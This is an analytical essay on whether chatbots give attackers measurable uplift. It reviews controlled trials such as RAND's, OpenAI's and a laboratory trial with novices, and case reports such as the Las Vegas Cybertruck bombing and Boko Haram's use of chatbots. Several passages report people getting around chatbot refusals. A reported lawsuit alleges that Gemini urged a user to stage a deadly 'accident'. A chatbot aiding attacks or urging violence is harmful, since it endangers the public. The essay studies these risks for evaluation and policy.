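# Controlled studies and real attacks as evidence that chatbots help attackers

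## What uplift means and what would count as evidence of it

Researchers, police forces and AI companies disagree about whether chatbots make attackers more capable than the internet already did. After a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025, the local sheriff called his use of ChatGPT a "game changer", according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. A year earlier, RAND, an American research institute, found that chatbots did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) also reported "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4, too small to be conclusive.

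These findings do not strictly contradict each other. The sheriff was describing what one man did with a chatbot. The experiments involved a different kind of weapon and compared people who had a chatbot with people who did not. They were designed to measure uplift, which is the difference that having a chatbot makes.

### The definition

Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with a chatbot than without it, when the person's other resources stay the same. Since almost everyone has the internet, the usual comparison is:

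uplift = P(success with chatbot and internet) − P(success with internet alone)

where P stands for probability. Some studies divide the first probability by the second instead, and so express uplift as a ratio.

In an invented example, 6 of 100 people succeed at a task with the internet alone, and 9 of 100 similar people succeed when they also have a chatbot. The uplift is 3 percentage points, or a success rate 1.5 times as high. It helps to know both figures, because a rise from 6 to 9 in a million also makes the rate 1.5 times as high, and a rise from 90% to 93% is also 3 points.

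Suppose the police arrest one of the nine. Their file describes one person who had a chatbot and succeeded, but includes nothing about the 91 who had a chatbot and failed, or about the group with the internet alone. The uplift in this example is real, but the person arrested probably did not need the chatbot. If chatbots never make anyone worse at the task, six of the nine would have succeeded without one, and the police cannot tell from the file which six.

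Nobody can watch the same person attempt the same task at the same moment both with and without a chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that researchers therefore estimate the effect by comparing groups. The counterfactual is what would have happened in the same case without the chatbot. A control group, whose members attempt the task without the chatbot, stands in for it.

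The word "uplift" is slightly unfortunate because it implies a positive effect. A chatbot can also waste a person's time or mislead them, in which case uplift is negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the neutral term "treatment effect" for this reason. It also lists conflicting uses of "uplift" among the organisations that publish on the subject. OpenAI, for instance, has used it to mean the improvement of one model version over another, with no human user in the comparison.

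### Four claims that are easy to confuse

News reports and official statements about attacks often conflate four claims: that the attacker used a chatbot, that the chatbot answered, that the answer was useful, and that the attacker would have done worse without it. Only the last is a claim about uplift, and the other three can all be true when it is false. For example, if a chatbot gives correct advice that a search engine would have returned in a minute, the advice is useful but the uplift is close to zero.

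A chatbot can also give an answer that doesn't help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-week trial with people who had little or no training in wet lab work, which involves handling biological materials. On one task, the chatbots readily gave answers but often named the wrong materials. Participants with chatbots first requested supplies sooner than the control group, but the two groups requested the correct supplies at similar rates.

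Users also can't be relied on to know whether a chatbot helped them. During the same trial, participants without chatbots grew more confident that one would have helped, while participants with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping. An attacker's opinion of a chatbot, in an interview or a diary, is therefore weak evidence of how the attacker would have done without it.

### Compared with what, and for whom

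Uplift depends on the baseline, meaning the resources the person would have had anyway. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, uses public tools as the baseline (ordinary internet search, published literature and online forums). For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and found that some studies limit the control group to basic internet search, while others give it human experts or alternative software. The choice matters because an attacker who has a chemist for a friend probably gains less from a chatbot than one with no trained contacts.

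When a company is deciding whether to release a model, the relevant baseline may be another model that anyone can already download. Against that baseline, a new chatbot may have no uplift, even if chatbots in general help attackers a lot. But if each new model is only slightly more helpful than the last, and the last one always serves as the baseline, every comparison looks reassuring while the total increase goes unmeasured. One person whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this the "boiling frog" problem.

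Even the plain internet is becoming hard to use as a baseline, because search engines now include AI features and participants in a control group can open a chatbot at home after the day's session. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological safety tests, raises both problems. Hong and colleagues gave participants laptops that blocked chatbots and AI search summaries, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasional use of AI tools. If chatbots do help, AI use in the control group makes the measured uplift smaller than the true uplift.

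Uplift also depends on who is using the chatbot. A complete beginner may not notice wrong answers, and an expert may not need the help. For most of their tasks, Gupta and colleagues recruited people between these extremes, who had passed at least one college course in a relevant science but had not finished a degree in it. Skill with chatbots matters too. One interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues to expect little uplift in someone who has never used such tools, but perhaps much more in the same person six months later. Real attackers do not sign up for experiments, so students and professionals stand in for them.

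An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a chatbot makes no difference to 99 people in a hundred but takes the other one from certain failure to certain success, the average uplift is one percentage point, which few experiments would detect. That effect would be negligible for most products, but not when the one person who succeeds would have a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

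How much uplift a study can detect depends partly on the task. A chatbot can't raise the success rate much when most people who try can already succeed with the internet. On a task that almost nobody can complete, it may help people get much further without any of them finishing. A result about pathogens is therefore weak evidence about bombs, and vice versa. Results vary even among weapons of mass destruction. Gupta and colleagues had 527 participants write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, and uplift passed their threshold only in the radiological one. Even within a single task, an experiment usually has to follow one route to the goal, and finding no uplift on that route does not rule it out on the others.

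Whether a study finds uplift also depends on what it counts as success. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of the people with chatbots completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, against 6.6% of the control group, so by that measure the chatbots did not help. But the chatbot group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it got through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. Readers can draw opposite conclusions from the trial, depending on whether they care about finished viruses or time saved. No ethical experiment can measure the harm done by an attack, and many studies measure something even further from one than laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues had experts score written plans that nobody would carry out, and Walsh (2024) pointed out that OpenAI's experiment tested whether people could find information, which is not the same as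 making a biological threat.

### Randomisation, significance and power

Researchers can measure uplift by randomly assigning participants to work with or without a chatbot and comparing how the two groups do. Comparing people who already use chatbots with people who don't could be misleading, because those who choose to use one may also be more determined or better with computers, and would then do better anyway. Random assignment should spread these and all other traits evenly between the groups, apart from chance differences.

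Luck can still favour one group, so researchers use significance tests. They assume that the chatbot makes no difference, then calculate the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data. This probability is the P value. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the P value is 0.05 (one in twenty) or less. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the calculation also assumes that everything else about the study went to plan. They also warn against reading significance as importance, because a very large study can detect a trivial effect. Gupta and colleagues guard against this by also requiring an improvement of at least a tenth of the scoring scale.

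The opposite mistake, missing a real effect, matters more for chatbots. Statistical power is the chance that a study of a given size detects a real effect. Even at 80% power, a common target, a study misses a real effect one time in five. Power falls quickly when success is rare. With the usual two-sided test, a trial needs about 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the invented difference between 6% and 9%. With 75 people in each group, it would miss the difference more than four times out of five. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total, and only three had more than 1,000.

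This is why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference". *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a review of medical trials, points out that cutting the number of participants makes a non-significant result more likely without making the two groups more alike. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, estimates that around half of research papers wrongly report a non-significant result as showing no effect.

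The trial by Hong and colleagues shows that a non-significant result can be compatible with a wide range of effects. Before it began, the researchers assumed that about 19% of the control group and 40% of the chatbot group would complete the core tasks, and 75 people per group were enough to detect a difference that large. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and only nine of 153 people completed them, five of them in the control group. The P value was 0.759, far from significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates, roughly the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Chatbots could therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers calculated afterwards that, with so few people succeeding, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the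 odds of success.

To show instead that a chatbot does not help, researchers first have to name the smallest uplift that would worry them, and then collect enough data to rule out an effect that large or larger. Halsey describes several ways to do this. The simplest is to check whether the whole confidence interval lies below the worrying value. If a doubling of the success rate is the smallest effect that matters, the interval from 0.24 to 2.62 fails the check because it extends above 2. In that case, the trial neither demonstrates uplift on the full task nor rules it out.

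The 0.05 cut-off is debatable. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, to reduce false alarms. At that level the invented trial would need about 2,000 people per group for the same power, and a trial that stayed small would miss more real effects. Whether the stricter cut-off is better depends on which error does more harm. Someone worried about biological weapons may well prefer a few false alarms to one missed effect.

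### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence on whether chatbots help attackers comes in three main kinds. A controlled uplift study compares people who have a chatbot with a control group. It is the only kind that measures uplift directly, but it uses volunteers, a substitute task, and whichever models were available at the time.

A case report is an account of one real attack or plot, drawn from police, court records, chat logs or interviews. The attacker's motive is real, and a chat log can show what the person asked and what the chatbot answered. But a case report offers only hints about what would have happened without the chatbot. The chatbot probably made a difference if the person had searched the web for weeks without success, then asked it and solved the problem that afternoon, but probably not if they had already found the answer elsewhere.

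In a refusal test, investigators pose as attackers and record whether chatbots answer. These tests cost little to run, are easy to repeat on every new model, and can reveal failures in a chatbot's safeguards. Gupta and colleagues describe results from this general kind of adversarial testing as "existence proofs". The results can show that a model can produce something dangerous, but without a control group they cannot show how much better a person does with the model's help.

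Chatbots might also increase the number of attacks by encouraging people to attempt ones they would otherwise never have started. The formula for uplift leaves out this effect. A controlled study cannot detect it because it assigns every participant the task, so any evidence would have to come from real cases.

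## Controlled experiments, from attack plans to laboratory work

The best-known early uplift studies, from RAND and OpenAI, came out in January 2024. They tested whether people could plan a biological attack on paper, and they used chatbots that are now several generations old.

### RAND's role-playing teams

In a RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams of three researchers play attackers. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios, in which the attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two each also had one of two unnamed chatbots from summer 2023, "LLM A" or "LLM B". A typical team combined a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone who knew chatbots well. Each team had seven weeks to write its plan, with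 at most 80 hours per person.

Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two scores and took the square root to get a "viability" score. This penalises lopsided plans, so a plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while one with two scores of 3 gets 3.0.

The internet-only teams averaged 3.52, the LLM A teams 3.64 and the LLM B teams 2.96. Together, the teams with chatbots averaged 0.22 points lower than the internet-only teams, with a P value of 0.64, so chance could easily explain the gap. No team wrote a plan that the experts considered good enough to carry out. Several teams complained that LLM A refused to answer detailed questions. LLM B was more forthcoming, but it gave its useful answers in small pieces, and checking them took time.

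This study compared eight teams with four. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a change of about one point, and that detecting a gap of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. They would therefore probably have missed an increase in the average from 3.5 to 4.2. Twelve teams are too few to support their headline finding that planning such an attack is beyond what these chatbots could assist with. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they write that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

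Three extra teams, all with chatbots, worked on the third scenario outside the main comparison. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or chatbots, and their scores of 2.12 and 1.25 were among the three lowest. The third team was skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards but had no background in biology or operations. It scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams.

Judging by the chat logs, skill with chatbots does not seem to explain the winning team's success. The team seems to have earned its biology score by reading academic papers diligently, and it did not rely on the chatbot for its central tactics. Its plan also faced less scrutiny, because only four experts scored it and they skipped the group discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The extra teams do show how much the people on a team mattered. With so much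 variation between teams, a modest effect of the chatbots would have been very hard to see.

### OpenAI's trial and two objections to it

OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use both GPT-4 and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. Everyone completed five written tasks, covering the stages of an attack from the initial idea to release, and typically spent 20 to 30 minutes on each. Graders who did not know which participants had GPT-4 scored the answers out of ten.

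GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and completeness by 0.82, compared with 0.25 and 0.41 for the students. The experts used a special version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get past its safeguards. The trial therefore does not show whether experts benefit more than beginners from the same chatbot. OpenAI suggests that the unrestricted version may also help explain why its trial found a small gain and RAND's found none.

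OpenAI called the gains inconclusive because none was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, chance would produce two or three "significant" gains even if GPT-4 gave no help. To account for this, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of comparisons.

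Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected that the correction was inappropriate and hid a worrying result. He is partly right. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that, and total accuracy is an obvious measure to test. The correction also makes real effects easier to miss, which OpenAI itself considers the more serious mistake when the subject is biological weapons. But OpenAI presents accuracy as one of five measures, and the correction is meant to guard against singling out the most striking one after seeing the results. The result doesn't prove that GPT-4 helped, though it probably did help a little on paper. Without the correction, the gain would still be only 0.88 points out of ten.

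Matthew Walsh argued that RAND and OpenAI both overstated what a test of planning can show. OpenAI wrote of uplift in "biological threat creation", for example, although nobody in its trial created anything. Further down in the reports, Mouton and colleagues at RAND note that they scored only the planning phase, and OpenAI notes that information alone is not enough to make a weapon. Walsh's criticism of the headlines is therefore fair, but it is a little harsh on the reports as a whole. A planning test exaggerates the danger if laboratory work is the real obstacle, but understates it if chatbots help most with fixing mistakes at the bench.

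### A larger test of planning

Gupta and colleagues tested planning on a much larger scale, with an unnamed Amazon model that the company had not yet released. The study used three groups to separate help with writing a plan from help with improving one. One group planned without the model, one had it from the start, and one planned without it on the first day and revised its plans with it on the second.

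In biology, with 45 to 49 people in each group, neither kind of help met the study's threshold for "material uplift". To meet it, a gain had to be large enough, be significant after a Bonferroni correction, and appear in both new and revised plans. A model could help people noticeably and still fail this test. In the chemical scenario, for instance, the model improved the operational side of revised plans, but not by enough to meet the threshold.

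The trial also didn't test a chatbot that the public could use. Amazon added safeguards after finding uplift in the radiological scenario, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat of the test.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested the practical work that these trials leave out. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, and set them goals without instructions. Participants had to work alone, find a procedure, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, but they could make as many attempts as they liked. The five tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes for anything dangerous.

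The chatbot group could use any model from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. The models ran without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using chatbots before they were randomly assigned to a group.

Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the chatbot group and 12% of the control group would complete the core sequence of three tasks. The actual figures, 5.2% and 6.6%, were so low that only a much larger trial could have reliably detected a doubling. For a two-sided test with a cut-off of 0.05 and 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

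n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups, and the 7.85 comes from the chosen cut-off and power. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, the bracketed term is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375. Dividing by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives 55, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 430 people per group. On the same schedule, those 860 people would spend more than 130,000 hours in the laboratory. Detecting even a tripling, from 5% to 15%, would take about 140 people per group, nearly twice as many as the trial had in each group.

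More people succeeded at some of the individual tasks, so those comparisons are more informative. Among everyone assigned to a group, no single task showed a significant difference in success rates. Cell culture, which involves keeping human cells alive and growing, came closest, with 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeding against 55.3% of the control group (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who stayed for nearly the whole trial, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025).

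That second result is significant by the usual standard, but it is fragile. Leaving out the people who dropped out can upset the balance that random assignment created. Hong and colleagues also used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, and a two-sided test would give a P value of about 0.05. Unlike OpenAI, they did not correct for testing several tasks.

After the trial, they also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that chatbots make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The interval for the core sequence has the same upper end by coincidence.) Under this model, the probability of at least some benefit is about 85%. In a separate analysis of how far people got through each task, the probability that chatbots helped them progress was 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

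These combined results suggest a modest benefit. I give them more weight than the comparison of the nine people who finished, because they use far more of the data. Someone who gets further without finishing still has no virus, though they might have finished with more time.

The other laboratory trial is much smaller. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had ten novices try to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. The people with chatbots did somewhat better, but with only ten participants, the difference could have been statistically significant only if the two groups' results had barely overlapped.

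### Why results on screens and in laboratories differ

Zhang, Knight and colleagues reported a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published in the same month as Hong and colleagues' trial. Novices with chatbots were "4.16 times more accurate" than novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology questions and computer exercises, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work.

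The 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, well above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The trial has weaknesses. Only ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, did all the written tasks, alternating between working with and without chatbots. Even though each person can answer many questions, ten people are a weak basis for conclusions about novices in general. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, usually one each. Some participants already had experience testing language models.

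Still, the gap between the two trials is probably real. Both used mostly the same generation of chatbots, so differences between models are unlikely to explain it. The small size of the laboratory trial doesn't fully explain it either, because that trial's combined estimate makes a gain of more than 2.62 times unlikely.

One reason for the gap is that people can pass on a chatbot's answer to a question but have to grow cells themselves. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, chatbots working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best chatbot scored 49% alone, while novices with chatbots scored 25%. The trial therefore partly measured how well people relayed answers that chatbots could give on their own. In the laboratory, participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Hong and colleagues suggest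 that demonstrations may convey manual technique better than text does.

The control groups also had very different baselines. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology, novices with only the internet scored 5% and even experts without chatbots scored 22%, so chatbots had a lot of room to help. In the laboratory, more than half of the control group managed cell culture, and they also learned something from failed attempts about what to try next.

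The one exception in Zhang and colleagues' results fits this explanation. On a long virology task, all participants received the key scientific paper, and those with chatbots scored slightly lower than the control group (53% against 58%). This suggests that chatbots add less when people already have the right source, although a mistake in the instructions makes the result less reliable.

Finally, at 17% accuracy, novices with chatbots were still wrong about five times out of six. A wrong answer to one of a set of separate questions loses only one mark, but an error in a laboratory procedure can ruin all the steps that follow. This seems to have happened in the trial by Hong and colleagues with molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), where the chatbots often produced incorrect sequences.

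These differences make it risky to compare headline multiples. Anthropic reported 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, but that is a ratio of average scores on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon. It does not mean that people were 2.53 times as likely to acquire one. Zhang and colleagues also note that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants.

In a 2026 trial that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 with AI help and 0.37 with the internet alone. The difference is significant, and these participants already had laboratory experience. But the trial again tested plans, and even the best plans were not fully workable.

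### How quickly the results go out of date

Scores in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) suggest that chatbots have improved since the trials of mid-2025. The chatbots that Zhang and colleagues tested averaged 41% when working alone on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, against 31% for experts. On a July 2026 release of the test, all 13 downloadable models that Reflection compared scored between 48% and 61%. The questions may have changed between releases, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but models that anyone can download now appear to do better than the leading companies' models did a year earlier.

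It is unclear how much a better chatbot would have changed the laboratory results. Fewer errors would probably help with cloning, where wrong sequences and materials hindered participants. But participants who used chatbots more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a photograph to a chatbot. If novices don't know what to ask or show, a more knowledgeable model may not help them much, at least until they get better at using it. Hong and colleagues expect both the models and people's skill with them to improve, and they warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

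## Attacks and plots in which chatbots were used

No case report has a control group, but some contain much better hints about the counterfactual than others.

### The Las Vegas Cybertruck

Matthew Livelsberger, who blew up the Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, was a 37-year-old Green Beret (a member of the US Army's special forces) who had deployed twice to Afghanistan. According to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025), he left notes calling the explosion a stunt and a "wake up call" for the country. The truck carried fuel, fireworks and other explosive material, and Livelsberger shot himself just before it exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries, and the hotel had almost no damage.

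He had questioned ChatGPT several days earlier, the day before he rented the truck in Denver. He asked how to acquire and use explosive materials, what he could legally buy, and which firearms would suit his plan. The police published his questions on slides. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said he knew of no earlier U.S. case of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had "responded with information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

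For the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), a reporter put the same 22 questions to ChatGPT within two weeks of the explosion. ChatGPT answered 21 of them in detail and declined one, about ammunition. This took less than eight minutes. Journalists at The Verge also tried the questions, and concluded in *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect* (2025) that most ordinary ways of searching would have found the same information.

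Livelsberger used ChatGPT, and OpenAI confirmed that it answered. Some of the answers were probably useful, since he had to buy his materials on the way. But nobody has shown that he would have done worse with a search engine, which is what uplift would require.

There is a reasonable case that Livelsberger would have found planning harder with only a search engine. David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, told the Review-Journal that someone using a search engine has to sort through results and read documents to find the relevant parts. Livelsberger's questions ranged over law, shopping and ballistics, so no single web page would have covered them all. In his state of mind, he might have made a mistake or lost his nerve during a long evening of reading.

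Andrew Maynard, who studies emerging technologies at Arizona State University, saw nothing in the exchanges that Livelsberger could not have found elsewhere. His view seems closer to the truth. Search engines are good at finding shops and gun laws, and a special forces soldier presumably knew more about weapons than most people. ChatGPT may have saved him a few hours, but he had several days, and there is no sign that the attack depended on the time saved.

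His search history could change this assessment, for example by showing that he had looked for the same information and failed to find it. Police were still examining his laptop and phone when they announced that he had used ChatGPT.

The weakness of the explosion doesn't show how much ChatGPT helped. Investigators described it as a relatively slow burn, much less destructive than the detonation of a high explosive. ChatGPT may have been little help, or he might have managed even less without it. He also may not have wanted a bigger explosion, if he really meant it as a stunt.

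Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected that a model should refuse some of the questions Livelsberger asked. Her criticism of OpenAI's safeguards may well be right, but he could still have searched the web if ChatGPT had refused.

### Later cases and the evidence behind them

The Las Vegas case is unusually well documented, because the police published the questions and the company confirmed that its chatbot had answered them. There is often less evidence for later cases.

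In November 2025, there was a deadly explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand, citing Tech Against Terrorism, a nonprofit that monitors extremists online. Even if this is correct, it shows only that the cell did research with ChatGPT. Judging how much ChatGPT helped would also require knowing whether its answers contributed to the bomb that exploded, and what other instructions or expertise the cell had.

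Police in Montreal said even less about a teenager they arrested in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. They alleged that the teenager had used AI "in the potential planning of an attack", but did not say that it had helped.

A lawsuit in California alleges that a chatbot gave a man his reason to attack. Dexter Ingram, a former counterterrorism official at the US State Department, describes the case in *The handler was the app*. In September 2025, Jonathan Gavalas drove armed to a storage facility near Miami airport to intercept a truck. He believed it was carrying a robot body for Gemini, Google's chatbot, which he took to be conscious and in love with him. According to his father's suit, Gemini had told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy the truck and kill any witnesses. No truck came, and he took his own life three days later. Google says Gemini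 told him repeatedly that it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line. The court has not ruled on the allegations.

If the lawsuit's allegations are true, comparing Gemini with a search engine misses how it affected Gavalas. Two months earlier, he had been using Gemini for shopping lists and travel plans, and a search engine is very unlikely to have sent him to wait for that truck. He was also going through a divorce and might have had a breakdown without Gemini, though probably not one that led to this plan. This would be an effect that the uplift formula leaves out, but one disputed lawsuit cannot show how often it happens.

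### What collections of cases add

Several organisations have started to collect cases. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, identified at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. In ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova analyse twelve violent plots in which the plotters used chatbots. They leave out propaganda, a common use of AI among extremists, to concentrate on preparations for attacks.

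Renard and colleagues describe AI as "quickly becoming a key feature in terrorist activities". Their cases show how plotters use chatbots, but not how common this is, because the researchers selected plots in which chatbots were used. The number of successful plots among the twelve also cannot show uplift without a comparison to the success rate of similar plots without chatbots.

Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) summarises another collection, by the researchers Broekaert and Webber. They found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025. The plotters used the tools to speed up research, visualise scenarios and get step-by-step guidance.

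Tech Against Terrorism keeps a broader list. According to Ingram, by July 2026 it contained more than 30 public cases in which AI had assisted terrorism or mass violence, and these were linked to more than 70 deaths. Chatbots did not necessarily cause those deaths, since an attacker who got one minor answer from a chatbot and then killed ten people would presumably add ten to the total.

### Boko Haram before and after chatbots

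Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge University, has collected more direct evidence about what attackers could have done without chatbots. For a report published in July 2026, she conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram, drawn from both of its rival factions, one of which is affiliated with Islamic State. Juelich had studied the group for almost a decade, and she told France 24, in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), that people opened up only after a lot of trust-building.

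HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarizes accounts of how the group's members used chatbots. Before attacks, they used them to identify captured military equipment, fix weapons and improve explosive devices. They also asked for tactical advice during operations and reviewed failures with chatbots afterwards. The tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. When a chatbot refused to answer, trained members could often get around the refusal.

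Foreign operatives with links to Islamic State came to the camps, handed out laptops and trained selected commanders. Both factions set up specialist AI units. A former commander described a 23-member unit that worked in a solar-powered room, according to an Al Jazeera article that appeared in the Dominican Republic Post as *'Just ask Grok'* (2026). Ordinary fighters generally had to pass their questions to a commander or the unit.

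Boko Haram's use of chatbots seems well established. Members of two rival factions that had trained through different contacts gave similar accounts. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what he had begun to find in his own research.

The interviews are especially valuable because the members could remember how the group had managed without chatbots. A chat log like Livelsberger's shows what the person asked, but not how far he would have got on his own. One of Juelich's interviewees said of the group's earlier devices, "Before, the bomb explosion was not that big, but then they studied it." He credited the improvement to advice from a chatbot. Another said that the group used to send 200 fighters on an attack and lose 60, but learned with the help of AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

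The earlier period is a rough control group because the organisation and its enemy stayed much the same and jihadists already had the internet. The size of an explosion is also easier to judge than how helpful a chatbot was, which volunteers in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues judged poorly.

But other things changed besides the use of chatbots. Juelich thinks that knowledge of AI spreads between armed groups by the same routes as weapons skills and battlefield tactics, so the foreigners who taught commanders to use chatbots could also have taught them about explosives. Fighters also learn from experience, and even without a chatbot, most commanders would reconsider their tactics after losing 60 of 200 men.

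The best-known episode in the report shows how hard it is to separate a chatbot's influence from other influences. Trenches had stopped fighters on motorcycles from reaching a Nigerian military base. "We saw in a movie how motorcycles can jump over bridges," a former member recalled in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. The group asked a chatbot how to do the same, mechanics adjusted the motorcycles, and the riders practised over their own trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight mastered the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, and the group crossed the trenches in its next attack.

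The idea came from a film, and much of the skill evidently came from practice. The chatbot may have supplied the technical steps, which could have been all the group still lacked, but a mechanic or a video of stunt riders might have supplied them too. Eighteen deaths also suggest that the advice was far from sufficient. A group less willing to lose its own men would probably have given up, so the episode is weak evidence of how much a chatbot would help a lone attacker.

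It is also unclear what the jump achieved. Ingram writes that the fighters went on to take the base. *Incident 1624* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, provisionally matches the episode to an attack on the town of Kukawa on 25 November 2024, in which fighters on motorcycles crossed trenches. The Nigerian news report cited in the entry does not mention AI, and it describes a state governor praising the military for decisively defeating the attackers. If the match is right, the attack failed even though the fighters crossed the trenches.

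The testimony has other weaknesses. Juelich carried out the interviews in 2025 and 2026, mostly about events in 2023 and 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), so interviewees had time to forget details or make their accounts neater. (Small Wars Journal dates the interviews mainly to 2023–2024, probably by confusing them with the period that the members described.) Because the factions restricted access to chatbots, some interviewees may have been repeating what they had heard from others. They might also have had reasons to exaggerate. A former bomb-maker might prefer to place some of the responsibility on a machine, and anyone might want to interest a researcher asking about AI.

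No chat logs or forensic tests are available to verify the accounts. Google disputes part of them. A spokesman told The New York Times, for *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*, that the company's experts had reviewed the research and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". Google has an interest in that conclusion, but a former fighter's memory of a chatbot's answer is not strong evidence against it.

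Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. The interviews do make some uplift likely, because several members described practical gains and the factions thought chatbots worth the cost of subscriptions, equipment and specialist staff. One former fighter, quoted in the Washington Examiner, valued AI for its accuracy because "trial and error can kill you". But the group had bomb-makers, engineers and foreign trainers, and it used models that are now about two years old. A beginner working alone might gain less because he could not carry out the advice, or more because he had nobody else to ask.

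### Who is missing from the record

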